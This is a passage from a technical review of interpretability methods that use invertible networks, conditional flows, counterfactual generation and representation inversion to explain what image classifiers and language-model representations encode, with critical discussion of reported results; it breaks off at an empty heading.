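A block that is too large can make its label less meaningful. The code colours each digit image using three random numbers, so three coordinates could in principle describe the colour completely. Because T is invertible, the remaining coordinates in a larger colour block cannot be empty, so they must hold either redundant colour information or something else. If the classifier discards colour, they may hold only other information. Each factor is labelled according to the pairs used to train it, so only tests of the trained factor can show what it holds.

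### Pairs from labels

Labels are the most direct source of pairs. For ColorMNIST, the released code pairs each image with either another image of the same digit or any image at random, with equal probability. In the first case it colours the two images independently, and in the second it gives both the same colour. The slant and thickness of the strokes are never the shared concept, so they belong in the residual factor.

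The random colouring ensures that a pair shares only what it should, but real photographs can't be controlled this way. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the code defines four concepts from existing labels: glasses, gender, the absence of a beard, and smiling. It picks one and finds a second photograph with the same label. But two people with beards are usually both men, so a pair meant to share only the beard often shares the gender too, which contradicts the model's assumption that the other factors are independent.

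*Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (Liu, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on separating the factors behind medical and other images, groups the method with other flows that learn from pairs of images with similar underlying factors. To learn a concept this way, it's enough to know that two images agree on it, without naming it or giving it a numerical value. Species labels can therefore define a factor for "kind of animal".

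### Pairs from two sketches

Many concepts have no labels. For these, Esser and colleagues ask the user for two sketches that differ in the concept, such as one with mostly round curves and one with mostly angular ones. A style transfer network, which redraws a photograph in the style of another picture, then makes two versions of every training image x, a round one x^a and an angular one x^b. Each image yields three training pairs: x with x^a, x with x^b, and x^a with x^b.

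These pairs differ in the concept and share everything else, so the pair loss has to work the other way round. Every factor except roundness, including the residual, now has the correlation σ between the two images. The roundness factor is the one that the model treats as independent:

ℓ = ½‖u^a‖² + ½‖u_F^b‖² + Σ_{k≠F} ‖u_k^b − σu_k^a‖² / (2(1 − σ²)) − log|det T′(h^a)| − log|det T′(h^b)|.

Here u^a and u^b are again the first and second members of the pair. In this form, the loss does penalise a change in roundness that appears in the residual factor.

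Drawing two sketches is much less work than labelling thousands of images, but the sketches alone do not define the concept. Esser and colleagues trained the style transfer network on photographs of animal faces and paintings from the WikiArt collection, and added a second network that penalises unrealistic results. The user means "roundness", but the factor will capture whatever the redrawing changes. If the round version is also softer or paler than the angular one, softness and paleness become part of the factor. Pairs that include the original photograph also differ because one image is a photograph and the other is redrawn. The penalty for unrealistic results can reduce this difference but probably not remove it. The user can check the redrawn images for such side effects before training T.

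### Meanings assigned afterwards

The user can also train T with the unsupervised loss and look for meanings later. To find a direction for "beard", the user collects some images with beards and some without, translates their hidden vectors, and subtracts the average u of the images without beards from the average u of those with beards. (The printed formula averages the images themselves, but according to the text they are encoded first.) Adding a multiple of this direction to the u of a new face and applying T⁻¹ should add a beard.

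This direction lies in the space of u, whereas a concept activation vector lies in the space of h. A straight line between two hidden vectors can pass through regions that no image maps to, and decoding a point there may give a blurred double image. In the space of u, the data roughly follow a normal distribution, so a straight line is more likely to stay among plausible values. T⁻¹ turns that line into a curved path through the hidden space.

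However, the unsupervised loss does not give individual coordinates a meaning. Rotating the axes of u changes neither ‖u‖² nor the absolute value of the determinant, so every rotation of a solution has the same loss. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that disentangled factors cannot be learned without some supervision or additional assumptions. A single coordinate of an unsupervised u is therefore no more likely to match a concept than a single coordinate of h. The user still has to supply examples to find a meaningful direction, although a few may be enough, and T does not need retraining for each new concept.

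## What happens when one factor is changed

If a block of u carries only the colour, changing that block should change only the colour. Esser and colleagues tested this with an autoencoder by decoding the edited vector and looking at the resulting image. A classifier produces no image, so they recorded how its scores changed instead.

### Swapping factors between images

For AnimalFaces, a collection of photographs of animal heads, an invertible interpretation network divided an autoencoder's code into a species factor and a residual factor. Combining the species factor of one photograph with the residual factor of another and decoding the result produces an image of the first animal's species looking in the same direction as the second animal. Nobody had labelled gaze direction, but it probably ended up in the residual factor because each training pair showed two animals of the same species,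 which often looked in different directions.

On DeepFashion, a set of photographs of clothed people, the same kind of swap combined one person's appearance with another person's pose. This is harder than swapping animal faces, which are all roughly aligned. Drawing the appearance factor at random produced new outfits in a fixed pose. On ColorMNIST, the method could swap the digit, the colour and the residual factor one at a time.

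The evidence is a few grids of images, which readers have to judge by eye. Esser and colleagues did not measure how often a swap succeeds, which they could have done by running a separate species classifier on the decoded images. The swaps also can't show that the species factor holds only the species. If photographs of one species usually had a green background, the background could move with the species factor, and the swap would still look successful.

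### Changing a factor inside a classifier

To test a classifier, Esser and colleagues start with the factors of a real image, change one of them in small random steps and keep the others fixed. After each step, they translate the factors back and record the classifier's scores and predicted class.

An ordinary random walk would drift to values that T never met in training. They therefore use an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards a centre. In its usual form, each coordinate of the factor follows

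next value = (1 − γ) · current value + η · noise,

where γ is the strength of the pull, η is the step size and the noise is standard normal. With γ = 0.1 and η = 0.44, the variance settles at about 1, as T's training assumes for the data. Without the pull, it would reach about 19 after 100 steps.

The pull's stated purpose is to keep the walk near the starting image, but in this form it pulls towards zero, the factor's average. After 50 steps, only 0.5% of the starting value remains. A long walk therefore covers the factor's whole range, which is arguably a better test than staying close to one image. The printed formula has −γ where the usual one has 1 − γ, which would flip the sign at every step if γ is positive.

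In the ColorMNIST classifier, changing the digit factor often changed the prediction, while changing the colour factor hardly affected the scores. Esser and colleagues also plotted the hidden vectors with UMAP, a method that places similar vectors close together on a plane. Changing the digit factor made the vector jump between the clusters of different digits, while changing the colour factor mostly left it in the cluster where it started. They conclude that the classifier is almost invariant to colour.

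That conclusion already follows from the classifier's accuracy of about 97% on randomly coloured digits. If two random colourings of the same digit get different predictions, at least one prediction is wrong, so at most about 6% of such pairs can differ. The experiment is therefore more useful for checking T, which passes, than for learning about the classifier. But it only partly checks the colour factor, because the scores could be just as steady if that block held no colour information.

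The second test used ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained to recognise the animals in AnimalFaces. T divided the classifier's 2,048-number hidden vectors into factors for greyness, roundness (the softness of contours) and everything else. Changing greyness did not affect the classifier's predictions, but changing roundness often did. Esser and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier relies partly on the shape of contours.

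Here the answer was not known in advance, so the result is more interesting but harder to trust. The roundness factor may include side effects of the style transfer, such as a change in sharpness. The result could be checked directly by running the classifier on the round and angular versions of the same photograph. If the predictions differ about as often as they do along the roundness factor, T correctly describes how the classifier responds, though the name "roundness" could still be wrong.

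### Sampling new images

In the 2020 paper, Esser and colleagues compare their method numerically with others only on image generation. They train T without any concepts, draw a random u from the standard normal distribution, apply T⁻¹ and decode the result into an image. They then compare the generated images with real ones using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID measures the difference between the two sets in the means and covariances of their features from a trained image-recognition network, so a lower score is better.

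| Dataset | With T | Best listed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.4 ± 0.1 | 6.7 ± 0.4 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 16.0 ± 0.1 | 21.5 ± 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 45.7 ± 0.3 | 55.2 ± 2.3 |
| CelebA (faces) | 20.2 ± 0.5 | 30.3 ± 1.0 |

The baselines are generators from earlier work. The best one on each dataset is a generative adversarial network, which learns by trying to fool a second network that looks for fakes. The gap on MNIST is within the variation between runs, but the gaps on the other three datasets are clear. Esser and colleagues attribute the improvement to the stable training of an autoencoder, which also avoids producing too little variety, a common failure of adversarial networks. Their own autoencoder also uses an adversarial loss, so T is not the only possible source of the improvement. They also report that their encoder and decoder have about a third as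 many weights as those of a rival autoencoder (5.9 million against 17.3 million for small images), but this count leaves out T, which is larger than either autoencoder.

These scores evaluate image generation and do not involve a classifier or any named factor. Rotating the axes of u would change what every coordinate means without changing the FID. A good FID supports one assumption behind the edits, that T⁻¹ maps typical values of u to codes that the decoder can turn into realistic images, but it can't show that any part of u matches a concept.

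### Beards and gender

Esser and colleagues trained T on CelebA without concepts, then moved four faces along a "beard" direction, the difference between the average u of faces with and without beards. In three of the four rows, the edit also changed the person's gender. They attribute this to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the data.

Computing the "beard" direction as a difference of averages is enough to make adding a beard also change gender. Suppose a collection has 20 bearded men, 30 beardless men and 50 women, and one coordinate of u is 1 for men and −1 for women. The average of that coordinate is 1 for the bearded faces and (30 − 50)/80 = −0.25 for the rest, so the "beard" direction shifts it by 1.25. Adding the direction to a woman's u moves the coordinate from −1 to 0.25, past the midpoint between women and men. The edit would change both beard and gender even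 if T separated them perfectly.

Subtracting the average for beardless men from the average for bearded men would keep gender out of the difference, since both averages are of men. But this requires gender labels, and the user has to suspect that gender is a confounder. Beards might also correlate with age or lighting.

Training T with labelled pairs does not remove the conflict, because the training treats the factors as independent and having a beard depends on gender. So either a block mixes the two concepts or the blocks depend on each other. In a supplementary experiment with named factors on CelebA, Esser and colleagues plotted the gender factor against a second factor and found an empty corner where bearded women would be, so the blocks were dependent. The same plot for ColorMNIST had no gap, because the random colouring supplies every combination of digit and colour.

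A user can still replace the beard block in a woman's u with a bearded man's, even though the training data contain no bearded women. T⁻¹ returns a hidden vector for any u, but neither T nor the decoder has had examples of this combination to learn from. The decoder might draw a bearded woman, a man or a blur.

The failed edit is thus good evidence that beards and gender are correlated in CelebA, but weak evidence about the autoencoder, whose code might well represent the two separately. Recomputing the direction from men only would help identify the cause. If women still turned into men along the new direction, the cause would more likely be T or the autoencoder than the correlation in CelebA.

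*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) describes the general pattern as partial factorisation, in which an invertible map can separate some concepts but leaves others merged in one block. It notes that this commonly happens when the merged concepts are correlated in the training data. Because the layers are invertible, another invertible map could in principle separate the merged concepts, but with almost no bearded women in the data, it is hard to tell which map would do so.

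By construction, changing one block of u leaves the other blocks unchanged. The beard case shows that concepts can still change together, since moving along the beard direction also changes gender. If a classifier's score for "wearing a tie" rises along that direction, the user cannot tell whether the classifier is responding to the beard or to gender.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. Adjusting an image's pixels along the gradient of the desired class can flip the prediction, but this usually adds faint noise that means nothing to a person. *Diffeomorphic Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Dombrowski, Gerken and Kessel, 2021) proposed following the gradient in the coordinates of a normalizing flow instead. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken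 and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further.

Their flow translates the image itself, whereas T translates the classifier's hidden vector. The method adjusts the translated image, z, to raise the target class's score, turns z back into an image after every step, and stops when the classifier's confidence in that class reaches 99%. The edit can change all of z, so nobody has to name a concept.

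To first order, a small gradient step in z changes the image by the pixel gradient multiplied by JJᵀ, where J contains the derivatives of the image with respect to z. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a well-trained flow, multiplying by JJᵀ suppresses directions in which the data hardly vary. If the data are normally distributed and the flow is linear, JJᵀ is the covariance matrix of the data.

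This special case also shows why correlated concepts remain a problem. Suppose hair colour and gender each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, while a noise pattern has variance 0.01 and is unrelated to either. The classifier ignores gender.

| Feature | Step along the pixel gradient | Step through the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 1 | 1 |
| Gender | 0 | 0.6 |
| Noise pattern | 5 | 0.05 |

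The flow removes nearly all of the noise, but it also changes the person's gender, which does not affect the classifier's decision. Both effects occur because the flow follows the covariances of the data. The changes in a realistic counterfactual therefore do not reliably show which features the classifier uses.

Dombrowski and colleagues first tested the method on points along a helix, where they could calculate exactly how far each result lay from the data. Over 1,000 runs, the median distance was 2.34 when they followed the gradient in the input space and 0.01 when they used the flow. They then turned fours into nines, dark hair into blond hair, and healthy chest X-rays into X-rays showing an enlarged heart. They also raised or lowered the count given by a model that counts pedestrians in a shopping mall.

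On CelebA, other, simpler classifiers also classified the blond counterfactuals as blond, but not the noisy pixel edits, and the counterfactuals' nearest neighbours were mostly images of blond people. These results are good evidence that the edits are more than noise, but they don't rule out side effects, since a simpler classifier trained on the same photographs may also associate blond hair with women.

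A flow on pixels needs a lot of memory because every layer must be as large as the image. For high-resolution images, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced it with autoencoders or adversarial generators, which are only approximately invertible. Tabular data is small enough for exact flows. *CeFlow* (2023) uses them on such data and reports more stable counterfactuals and much shorter generation times. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a flow that also accounts for how much an ensemble of models agrees. Users can then choose how robust a counterfactual should be to replacing one model with another, without retraining the flow.

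For images, the field has largely moved from flows to diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) describe this shift in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* and return to the problem of correlated concepts. In CelebA, blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing heavy makeup, and methods that move straight across a classifier's decision boundary can change hair and gender together. Their system, DiDAE, instead moves an image's hidden vector along one direction at a time, up to the most extreme value found in real data, and a diffusion model generates the resulting image.

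One version of DiDAE is close to a linear T. It fits a set of perpendicular directions to labelled concepts, and further perpendicular directions fill the remaining dimensions and serve as the residual factor. On a synthetic task, DiDAE made about 48 counterfactuals a second, while the strongest slower method made about 0.02. The slower method's counterfactuals were better for repairing a biased classifier, scoring 91 against 77 for DiDAE's.

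DiDAE can also search for shortcuts. In a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, it identified a view down a receding railway track as a shortcut. Retraining on the edited images raised the average accuracy across groups with and without this view from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removes about a fifth of the errors. In this search, Bender and colleagues count an edit only if the real classifier's prediction changes and the intended component has moved in the decoded image. This test is stricter than judging images by eye, but it does not require the other components to stay unchanged.

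### Sentences and language models

In *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks*, Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2023) applied the Heidelberg method to text. They trained an autoencoder that compresses short science sentences into 32 numbers, froze it, and trained an invertible network on those numbers. The concepts are words in particular grammatical roles, such as "animals" as the one who acts or "require" as the verb.

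Supervised training pulls all sentences that share a word and role towards a common centre, so each concept occupies a region of the space rather than its own block of coordinates. A user can move a sentence between regions but can't swap one factor while leaving the rest unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the regions separate by training simple classifiers to tell apart four kinds of acting subject (humans, animals, plants and "something"). They also scored how smoothly sentences change along a straight line between two points, with higher scores meaning smoother changes. Optimus is an earlier language autoencoder.

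| Representation | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Naive Bayes accuracy | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus | 97.2% | 93.4% | 0.220 |
| Autoencoder without translation | not reported | not reported | 0.259 |
| Invertible network, unsupervised | 93.8% | 95.8% | 0.251 |
| Invertible network, supervised | 97.9% | 97.8% | 0.282 |

The supervised version performs best throughout, though its lead in accuracy is sometimes small. The unsupervised version is slightly less smooth than the autoencoder it translates, so the improvement seems to come from the labels rather than from invertibility itself.

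In one example, ten steps led from "humans require freshwater for survival" to "animals require food to survive". With the supervised network, all ten sentences used the verb "require". With Optimus, only five did, and the others had humans producing, converting or eating things. Across 200 sentence pairs, the supervised network preserved the shared word and role better, especially for verbs. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of plug-in network, with ten invertible blocks.

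More recent work edits the hidden vectors of large language models while they generate text. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) learns a flow that gradually moves a hidden vector h to h′, guided by a written description of the desired behaviour. The movement depends on h, whereas a fixed steering vector adds the same shift to every hidden vector. *UniSteer* (2026) runs such a flow backwards and then puts the edited vector into the unchanged model. Both methods are designed to control the model's behaviour and have no named blocks for a user to read, so they explain less about h than T is meant to.

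### Checking an edit against the real alternative

The decoded image may also fail to match the edited code. If a user changes u, computes h* and decodes it, encoding the new image should give h* again, but an ordinary autoencoder doesn't guarantee this. *Déjà-VAE* (2026) addresses this problem by building encoders from a relative of the coupling layer that outputs fewer numbers than it receives. Such an encoder has no full inverse, but it has a matching decoder whose output always encodes back to the code it was given.

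A stronger test compares the edit with what the network would have computed if the world had been different. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) applies this test to a transformer that makes predictions about a simulated world from a sequence of frames. A learned map, which need not be invertible, writes an edited state of the world into the transformer's hidden layers. As a control, the researchers ran the transformer on the full history of the edited world and copied the resulting hidden state into the original run. Copying failed at the input layer, worked by layer 1 and changed the prediction almost exactly as intended from the middle of the network on. The learned map followed a similar pattern.

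Another test checked whether the map was only altering the latest input. Replacing one frame with a picture of the edited world was not enough to match the map's effect. That took three frames, so the map must change more than the current frame.

ColorMNIST would allow the same comparison for T. One could take a red seven, replace its colour factor with that of a green image, and compute the resulting hidden vector h*. One could then colour the original seven green and run it through the classifier's layers g. If T separates colour from everything else, the two hidden vectors should be nearly the same.

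## Recovering what the network has discarded

Recolouring a seven and recomputing h tests one change that the user already had in mind. To find out what else the digit classifier ignores, the user can work backwards from h to the images that could have produced it. There is usually more than one. If the classifier discards colour, for example, the red and green sevens produce the same h. A method that turns this h into a single image has to get the colour from somewhere other than h, so the image's colour is not evidence about the classifier.

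### One image for each vector

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, search for a matching image directly. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent to minimise

‖g(x) − h‖² / ‖h‖² + a penalty on unnatural images.

One part of the penalty keeps the pixel values in a normal range, and the other discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels. The search can end at different images, so repeating it gives some idea of which image details h does not determine. In a network almost identical to AlexNet, images reconstructed from the last layers' representations of a flamingo photograph showed several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and scales.

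They measured the mismatch as the distance between g(x) and h, divided by the average distance between the vectors of two different photographs. At the last layer it was 8.5% with their preferred penalty and 5.3% with one a hundred times weaker. With a much weaker penalty, the vectors still matched very closely, but the images barely resembled photographs. The network gives almost the same vector to a photograph and to an unrecognisable image, and the penalty favours the more natural one.

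*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* instead trains a decoder to predict the image from h, using squared pixel error as the loss. After training, this takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the search. When many images share one vector, the prediction with the smallest expected error is their average. The paper therefore treats blur as a measure of invariance. If h doesn't contain the exact position of an edge, the decoder blurs the edge.

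Averaging can also hide information that h contains. Suppose the classifier's h determines the exact shape of a seven but contains nothing about colour. If the random colours of the digit and the background follow the same distribution, their averages are equal, so the best prediction is a plain grey square with no seven in it.

For AlexNet's higher layers, the search produced sharper images but lost the colours and positions of objects, while the decoder recovered both approximately. This is probably because colour has only a small effect on h in those layers. A search can match h to within a few per cent and still get the colour wrong, but a decoder trained on many photographs can learn to use the weak signal.

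In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) made the decoder's images sharper by changing the loss. They point out that a plain grey image has half the pixel error of a correct zebra pattern shifted by one stripe, although the shifted pattern looks far more like a zebra. Their loss combines the pixel error with a term that compares features a trained network extracts from the original and decoded images, and an adversarial term that rewards realism. The decoder still returns only one image per vector, and its made-up details now look sharp too.

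To see which image details h does not determine, a user needs several plausible images for the same vector. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, obtained them by sampling from an autoregressive model of images conditioned on h. Models of this type have mostly worked with very small images, such as 32 by 32 pixels.

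### A conditional invertible network

Rombach and colleagues represent the missing information as a list of numbers, v, which together with h determines the image. They can then keep h fixed and vary v.

The method starts with an autoencoder trained on images like those the user wants to explain. Its code, *a*, includes what the network may have discarded, such as colour or pose. The code has 64 numbers for ColorMNIST and 128 for photographs of faces and animals. The same autoencoder can be used for every layer of a network and for other networks, which makes the results easier to compare.

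They then train an invertible network V, which uses h to turn the code a into v and back:

v = V(a | h), a = V⁻¹(v | h).

V consists of coupling layers like those in T, except that h is an extra input to the small networks that compute the scales and shifts. V is still invertible because h is known in both directions. The loss is the same as for T when there are no named concepts, which is the average of ½‖v‖² − log|det V′(a | h)| over the training images. The autoencoder and the network under study stay fixed.

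This loss is lowest when v follows a standard normal distribution for every value of h. In that case v is independent of h, so it contains no information that h already provides. If v still depended on the digit, its values would differ between sevens and threes, and V could lower the loss by using h to remove the difference.

For example, suppose a and h are normally distributed single numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The best V computes v = (a − 0.6h)/0.8, with the inverse a = 0.6h + 0.8v. An image with a = 2 and h = 2 has v = 1. If we keep h at 2 and draw new values of v, the codes vary around 1.2 with a variance of 0.64, so v accounts for 64% of the code's total variance. If the correlation were 0.99, v would account for only 2%. We can measure how much the network has discarded by how far a moves when v changes, but not by the number of coordinates in v, which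 is always the same as in a.

To explain an image, the user computes h, draws several values of v from the standard normal distribution, applies V⁻¹ to each and decodes the resulting codes into images. The representation h should contain the properties that stay the same across these images and lack those that vary.

The user can judge this by eye or apply the earlier translator T to the autoencoder's code a, giving u = T(a). The user can then calculate how much of each named factor's variance comes from h and how much from v.

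All of this assumes that the code a contains everything in h that matters, but a short code may not. In one experiment, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet produces 12,544 numbers for each image, while the code has 128. If that layer records the exact pattern of an animal's fur and the code does not, no sample can show that pattern.

### Image quality by layer

Rombach and colleagues compared their samples with images from Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder, which they rebuilt with their own architecture and trained on the same animal photographs. The table gives the FID for five layers of AlexNet (lower is better).

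| Layer of AlexNet | Samples using V | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 23.6 ± 0.5 | 25.2 |
| First fully connected layer | 24.3 ± 0.7 | 24.9 |
| Second fully connected layer | 24.9 ± 0.4 | 27.2 |
| Class scores | 26.4 ± 0.4 | 36.1 |
| Class probabilities | 27.4 ± 0.3 | 352.6 |

The two methods perform similarly for the first three layers. The decoder does worse on the class scores and fails completely on the class probabilities, where h contains the least information about the image. Some of that failure may come from rebuilding the decoder, because Dosovitskiy and Brox reported that their original could recover texture, colour and position even from class probabilities.

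These scores do not measure whether the samples fit h. A generator that ignored h and drew a random realistic animal each time would also get a good FID. The nearly constant scores in the middle column are evidence that V leads to codes the decoder can turn into realistic images, even when h determines almost nothing about the image.

### Glasses in a face recogniser

FaceNet turns a photograph of a face into a vector, so that photographs of the same person end up close together. Rombach and colleagues drew 250 samples for each of 100 photographs at several of the network's layers and measured how much the pixels varied. The variance grew roughly exponentially with depth, and the pose varied more in samples from deeper layers, which is desirable for face recognition.

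Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so information that one layer has discarded cannot reappear in the next. With a perfect V and autoencoder, the average variance could therefore never fall with depth. Most of the measured increase happens in the deepest layers.

More surprisingly, glasses worn in the original photograph were still visible in the average of the samples, even at the last layer. Rombach and colleagues also used T to replace one factor of a face at a time and measured how much FaceNet's output changed. Glasses and gender had the largest effects. They conclude that FaceNet treats glasses as part of a person's identity and suggest that it may fail to recognise people who put them on.

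The two results support each other, but neither measures recognition errors. Average distances show which edits matter most but don't show whether the edited face moves far enough to count as another person. The samples alone would be weaker evidence because V learns from CelebA's celebrity photographs, and if a celebrity nearly always wears glasses, V could learn to add them from the identity alone. Photographs of the same people with and without glasses would settle the question.

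### A digit classifier during training

Rombach and colleagues took 20 snapshots of SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, as it trained on ColorMNIST, between the start and step 40,000. For each snapshot, they trained a separate V and computed the share of each factor's variance that came from h. The supplement gives exact values for two snapshots.

| Share of the factor's variance explained by h | Step 4,000 | Step 36,000 |
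|---|---|---|
| Digit | 2.57% | 36.08% |
| Background colour | 38.44% | 2.76% |

Before training, h mainly contained the background colour and, to a lesser extent, the digit colour. That makes sense because colour is directly present in the pixels, most of which belong to the background. The big change came between steps 10,000 and 15,000, and the digit's share rose with the classifier's accuracy. SqueezeNet had mostly removed the colour by this layer, although it could have kept it here and ignored it in later layers.

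The percentages are better for comparing snapshots than for measuring information. At step 36,000, samples from the same h nearly always show the same digit, yet h explains only 36% of the variance in the digit factor. The remaining variance presumably comes from differences between samples of the same digit. A colour share of 2.76% could still be enough for another classifier to read the colour from h.

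An imperfect V can also make a network look more invariant than it is. If h contains a faint trace of colour that V fails to learn, the samples will vary in colour as if the network had discarded it.

### Adversarial images and texture

The explicit v is useful for studying attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. After one such attack, a photograph of a Siamese cat looked unchanged to a person, but ResNet-101, a deep image classifier, labelled it a mountain lion.

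Rombach and colleagues computed v from the original photograph and the hidden vector h* from the attacked image, then decoded V⁻¹(v | h*). Since v is unchanged, any difference in the decoded image must come from the change in h. They repeated this at several layers, and the decoded cat gradually turned into the attack's target in the deeper ones, where v also explained a larger share of the code's variance.

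They conclude that increasing invariance makes the network vulnerable. But the attack's effect and the invariance both grow with depth, so their correlation across the layers of a single network is weak evidence that one causes the other. V was also trained only on vectors of ordinary photographs. An attacked vector may be unlike any of them, and the decoder could turn it into a clean picture of a mountain lion even if the vector still has much in common with a cat's.

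Another experiment tested an earlier hypothesis that classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. Rombach and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet with one trained on stylised images, in which texture does not reliably indicate the class. When they gave the ordinary version a patch of pure texture, the samples showed whole objects of the corresponding class, but when they gave it stylised images, the samples no longer matched the objects. The version trained on stylised images recognised them and could also turn sketches into realistic pictures.

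The images in this experiment came from BigGAN, an existing generator that produces images of objects from the thousand ImageNet classes. Its input, which takes the place of the code a, includes a description of the class. The generator was therefore likely to turn a patch of fur into a whole animal whatever else h contained, so the samples show little more than which class h is closest to. The comparison is still informative because both versions of ResNet-50 used the same generator and responded differently to the same images.

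### Encoding the samples again

A sample is only a correct inversion if the network maps it back to h. To check this, the user runs the decoded image through g and measures the distance

‖g(D(a)) − h‖,

where D is the autoencoder's decoder. Rombach and colleagues report no such distances. Mahendran and Vedaldi do, and their search minimises this distance by design.

The result needs a reference value because the autoencoder never rebuilds an image perfectly. The user could encode the original photograph, decode it unchanged and measure how far its hidden vector moves from h. If the samples are much further from h than this rebuilt photograph is, V is the cause. If both are equally far, the autoencoder is the more likely cause.

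*High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) uses a diffusion model for a similar check. The model takes h as an extra input at every step and needs neither a separate autoencoder nor labels. Its random starting noise takes the place of v, so repeated runs with the same h give different images.

They ran each generated image back through the network and ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by their distance from it in the hidden space. The photograph that supplied h has rank 1 if it is the closest.

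| Network that supplied h | Average rank of the original photograph |
|---|---|
| DINO | 1.00 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 |
| SwAV | 1.01 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 |
| Classifier trained with labels | 5.65 |

For the first four networks, which learned without labels, the generated images nearly always had the original as their nearest neighbour. With DINO and SimCLR, they were also closer to the original than its nearest neighbour in the ImageNet training set. That is good evidence of a match, but photographs can be far apart in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so a sample could be closer to h than any other photograph is and still differ noticeably from it.

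The result is worse for the classifier trained with labels. Bordes and colleagues suggest that such training packs images of one class closely together, so a small error can change the nearest neighbour. Even if they are right, a good match is less certain for networks trained with labels, and Rombach and colleagues mostly studied such networks.

### What networks trained without labels keep

Bordes and colleagues used their model to test the common belief that self-supervised networks ignore alterations to a photograph, such as a different crop or different colours. One might expect this because the networks learn to give altered copies of a photograph similar representations.

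The samples suggest that the representation people normally use still contains the object's size, the colours of the background and whether the photograph was in colour, although it seems insensitive to vertical shifts. During training, a small network called the projector follows this representation, and the training objective applies to the projector's output. Samples generated from that output varied much more. Users usually discard the projector after training. A simple classifier is about 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate on the projector's output than on the representation before it.

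The samples can also reveal uncertainty. When a classifier trained on h was very confident, all the samples belonged to the same class as the original photograph. For the least confident predictions, the samples did not seem to belong to any one class.

Bordes and colleagues also repeated the attack experiment. When the classifier was trained with labels, an attacked photograph of a dog produced samples of a lion. With SimCLR and SwAV, the samples continued to show dogs until the attack was strong enough for a person to see. The comparison covers only a few examples, but it suggests that the shift in the hidden vector depends on how the network was trained.

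### Details that come from the generator

The details in a sample can come from h or from the images that trained the generator. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* separates the two with an experiment on older image features computed from greyscale photographs, which contain no colour. The decoder still often coloured grass, trees, sea and sky correctly, because it had learned their usual colours. It left some people grey and occasionally used a wrong colour.

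Someone who saw only the green grass could easily think that the features contained colour. Drawing several samples would not correct this mistake, because if grass is green in all the training photographs, it will be green in every sample. A property can therefore stay constant across samples without being in h.

A generator can also fail to show information that is in h. Bordes and colleagues tried to rebuild simplified street scenes, in which each kind of object is a patch of a single colour, from their DINO vectors. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did this badly. A second one, trained on such street scenes, rebuilt them very faithfully from vectors produced by the same unchanged DINO network, so h did contain the information that the first model failed to show.

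Comparing generators trained on different images is a useful check. If a detail appears in only one generator's output, the user should find out whether that generator is adding it or the other cannot draw it.

### Metamers

Natural-looking samples also leave out most of the images that a network does not distinguish. Such images are metamers, which are physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. *MAME*, a method for exploring metamers with human feedback, is based on the idea that they must share whatever the system is sensitive to. Rombach and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their samples, but metamers do not have to look natural.

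In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated metamers by starting from white noise and adjusting it until a chosen layer responded almost as it did to a real photograph. In most experiments they used no penalty for unnatural images. They accepted a metamer only if the layer's responses matched much more closely than for random pairs of inputs on three measures, and if the network assigned the metamer to the same class as the photograph.

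They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard image networks, people recognised metamers from the early layers but were close to chance on those from the last layers. Many of these late metamers looked like noise. Two speech networks gave similar results, and their late metamers sounded like noise instead of words. Networks trained without labels did not do much better, even though they are trained explicitly to learn useful invariances.

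Most of these invariances seem to be specific to each network. Other networks also tended to misclassify metamers generated from a network's last layers, and the metamers that were hard for other networks were mostly hard for people too. If the networks had discarded only what the task makes irrelevant, they should have recognised each other's metamers.

These results complicate the findings about texture and attacks. The samples of Rombach and colleagues showed ResNet-50 relying more on shape after training on stylised images, but Feather and colleagues found that this training did not make the network's metamers easier to recognise. A network can use shape to classify a sketch and still map a photograph and some patterns without a recognisable shape to the same vector.

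Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly, made the metamers easier to recognise, though not as easy as real photographs. But among 25 networks trained this way, the ones that resisted attacks better did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks equally well, but one's metamers were much easier to recognise than the other's. Sharing people's invariances and resisting attacks are therefore partly separate properties, which is another reason to doubt that growing invariance alone explains the attack on the Siamese cat.

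### Restricting samples to natural images

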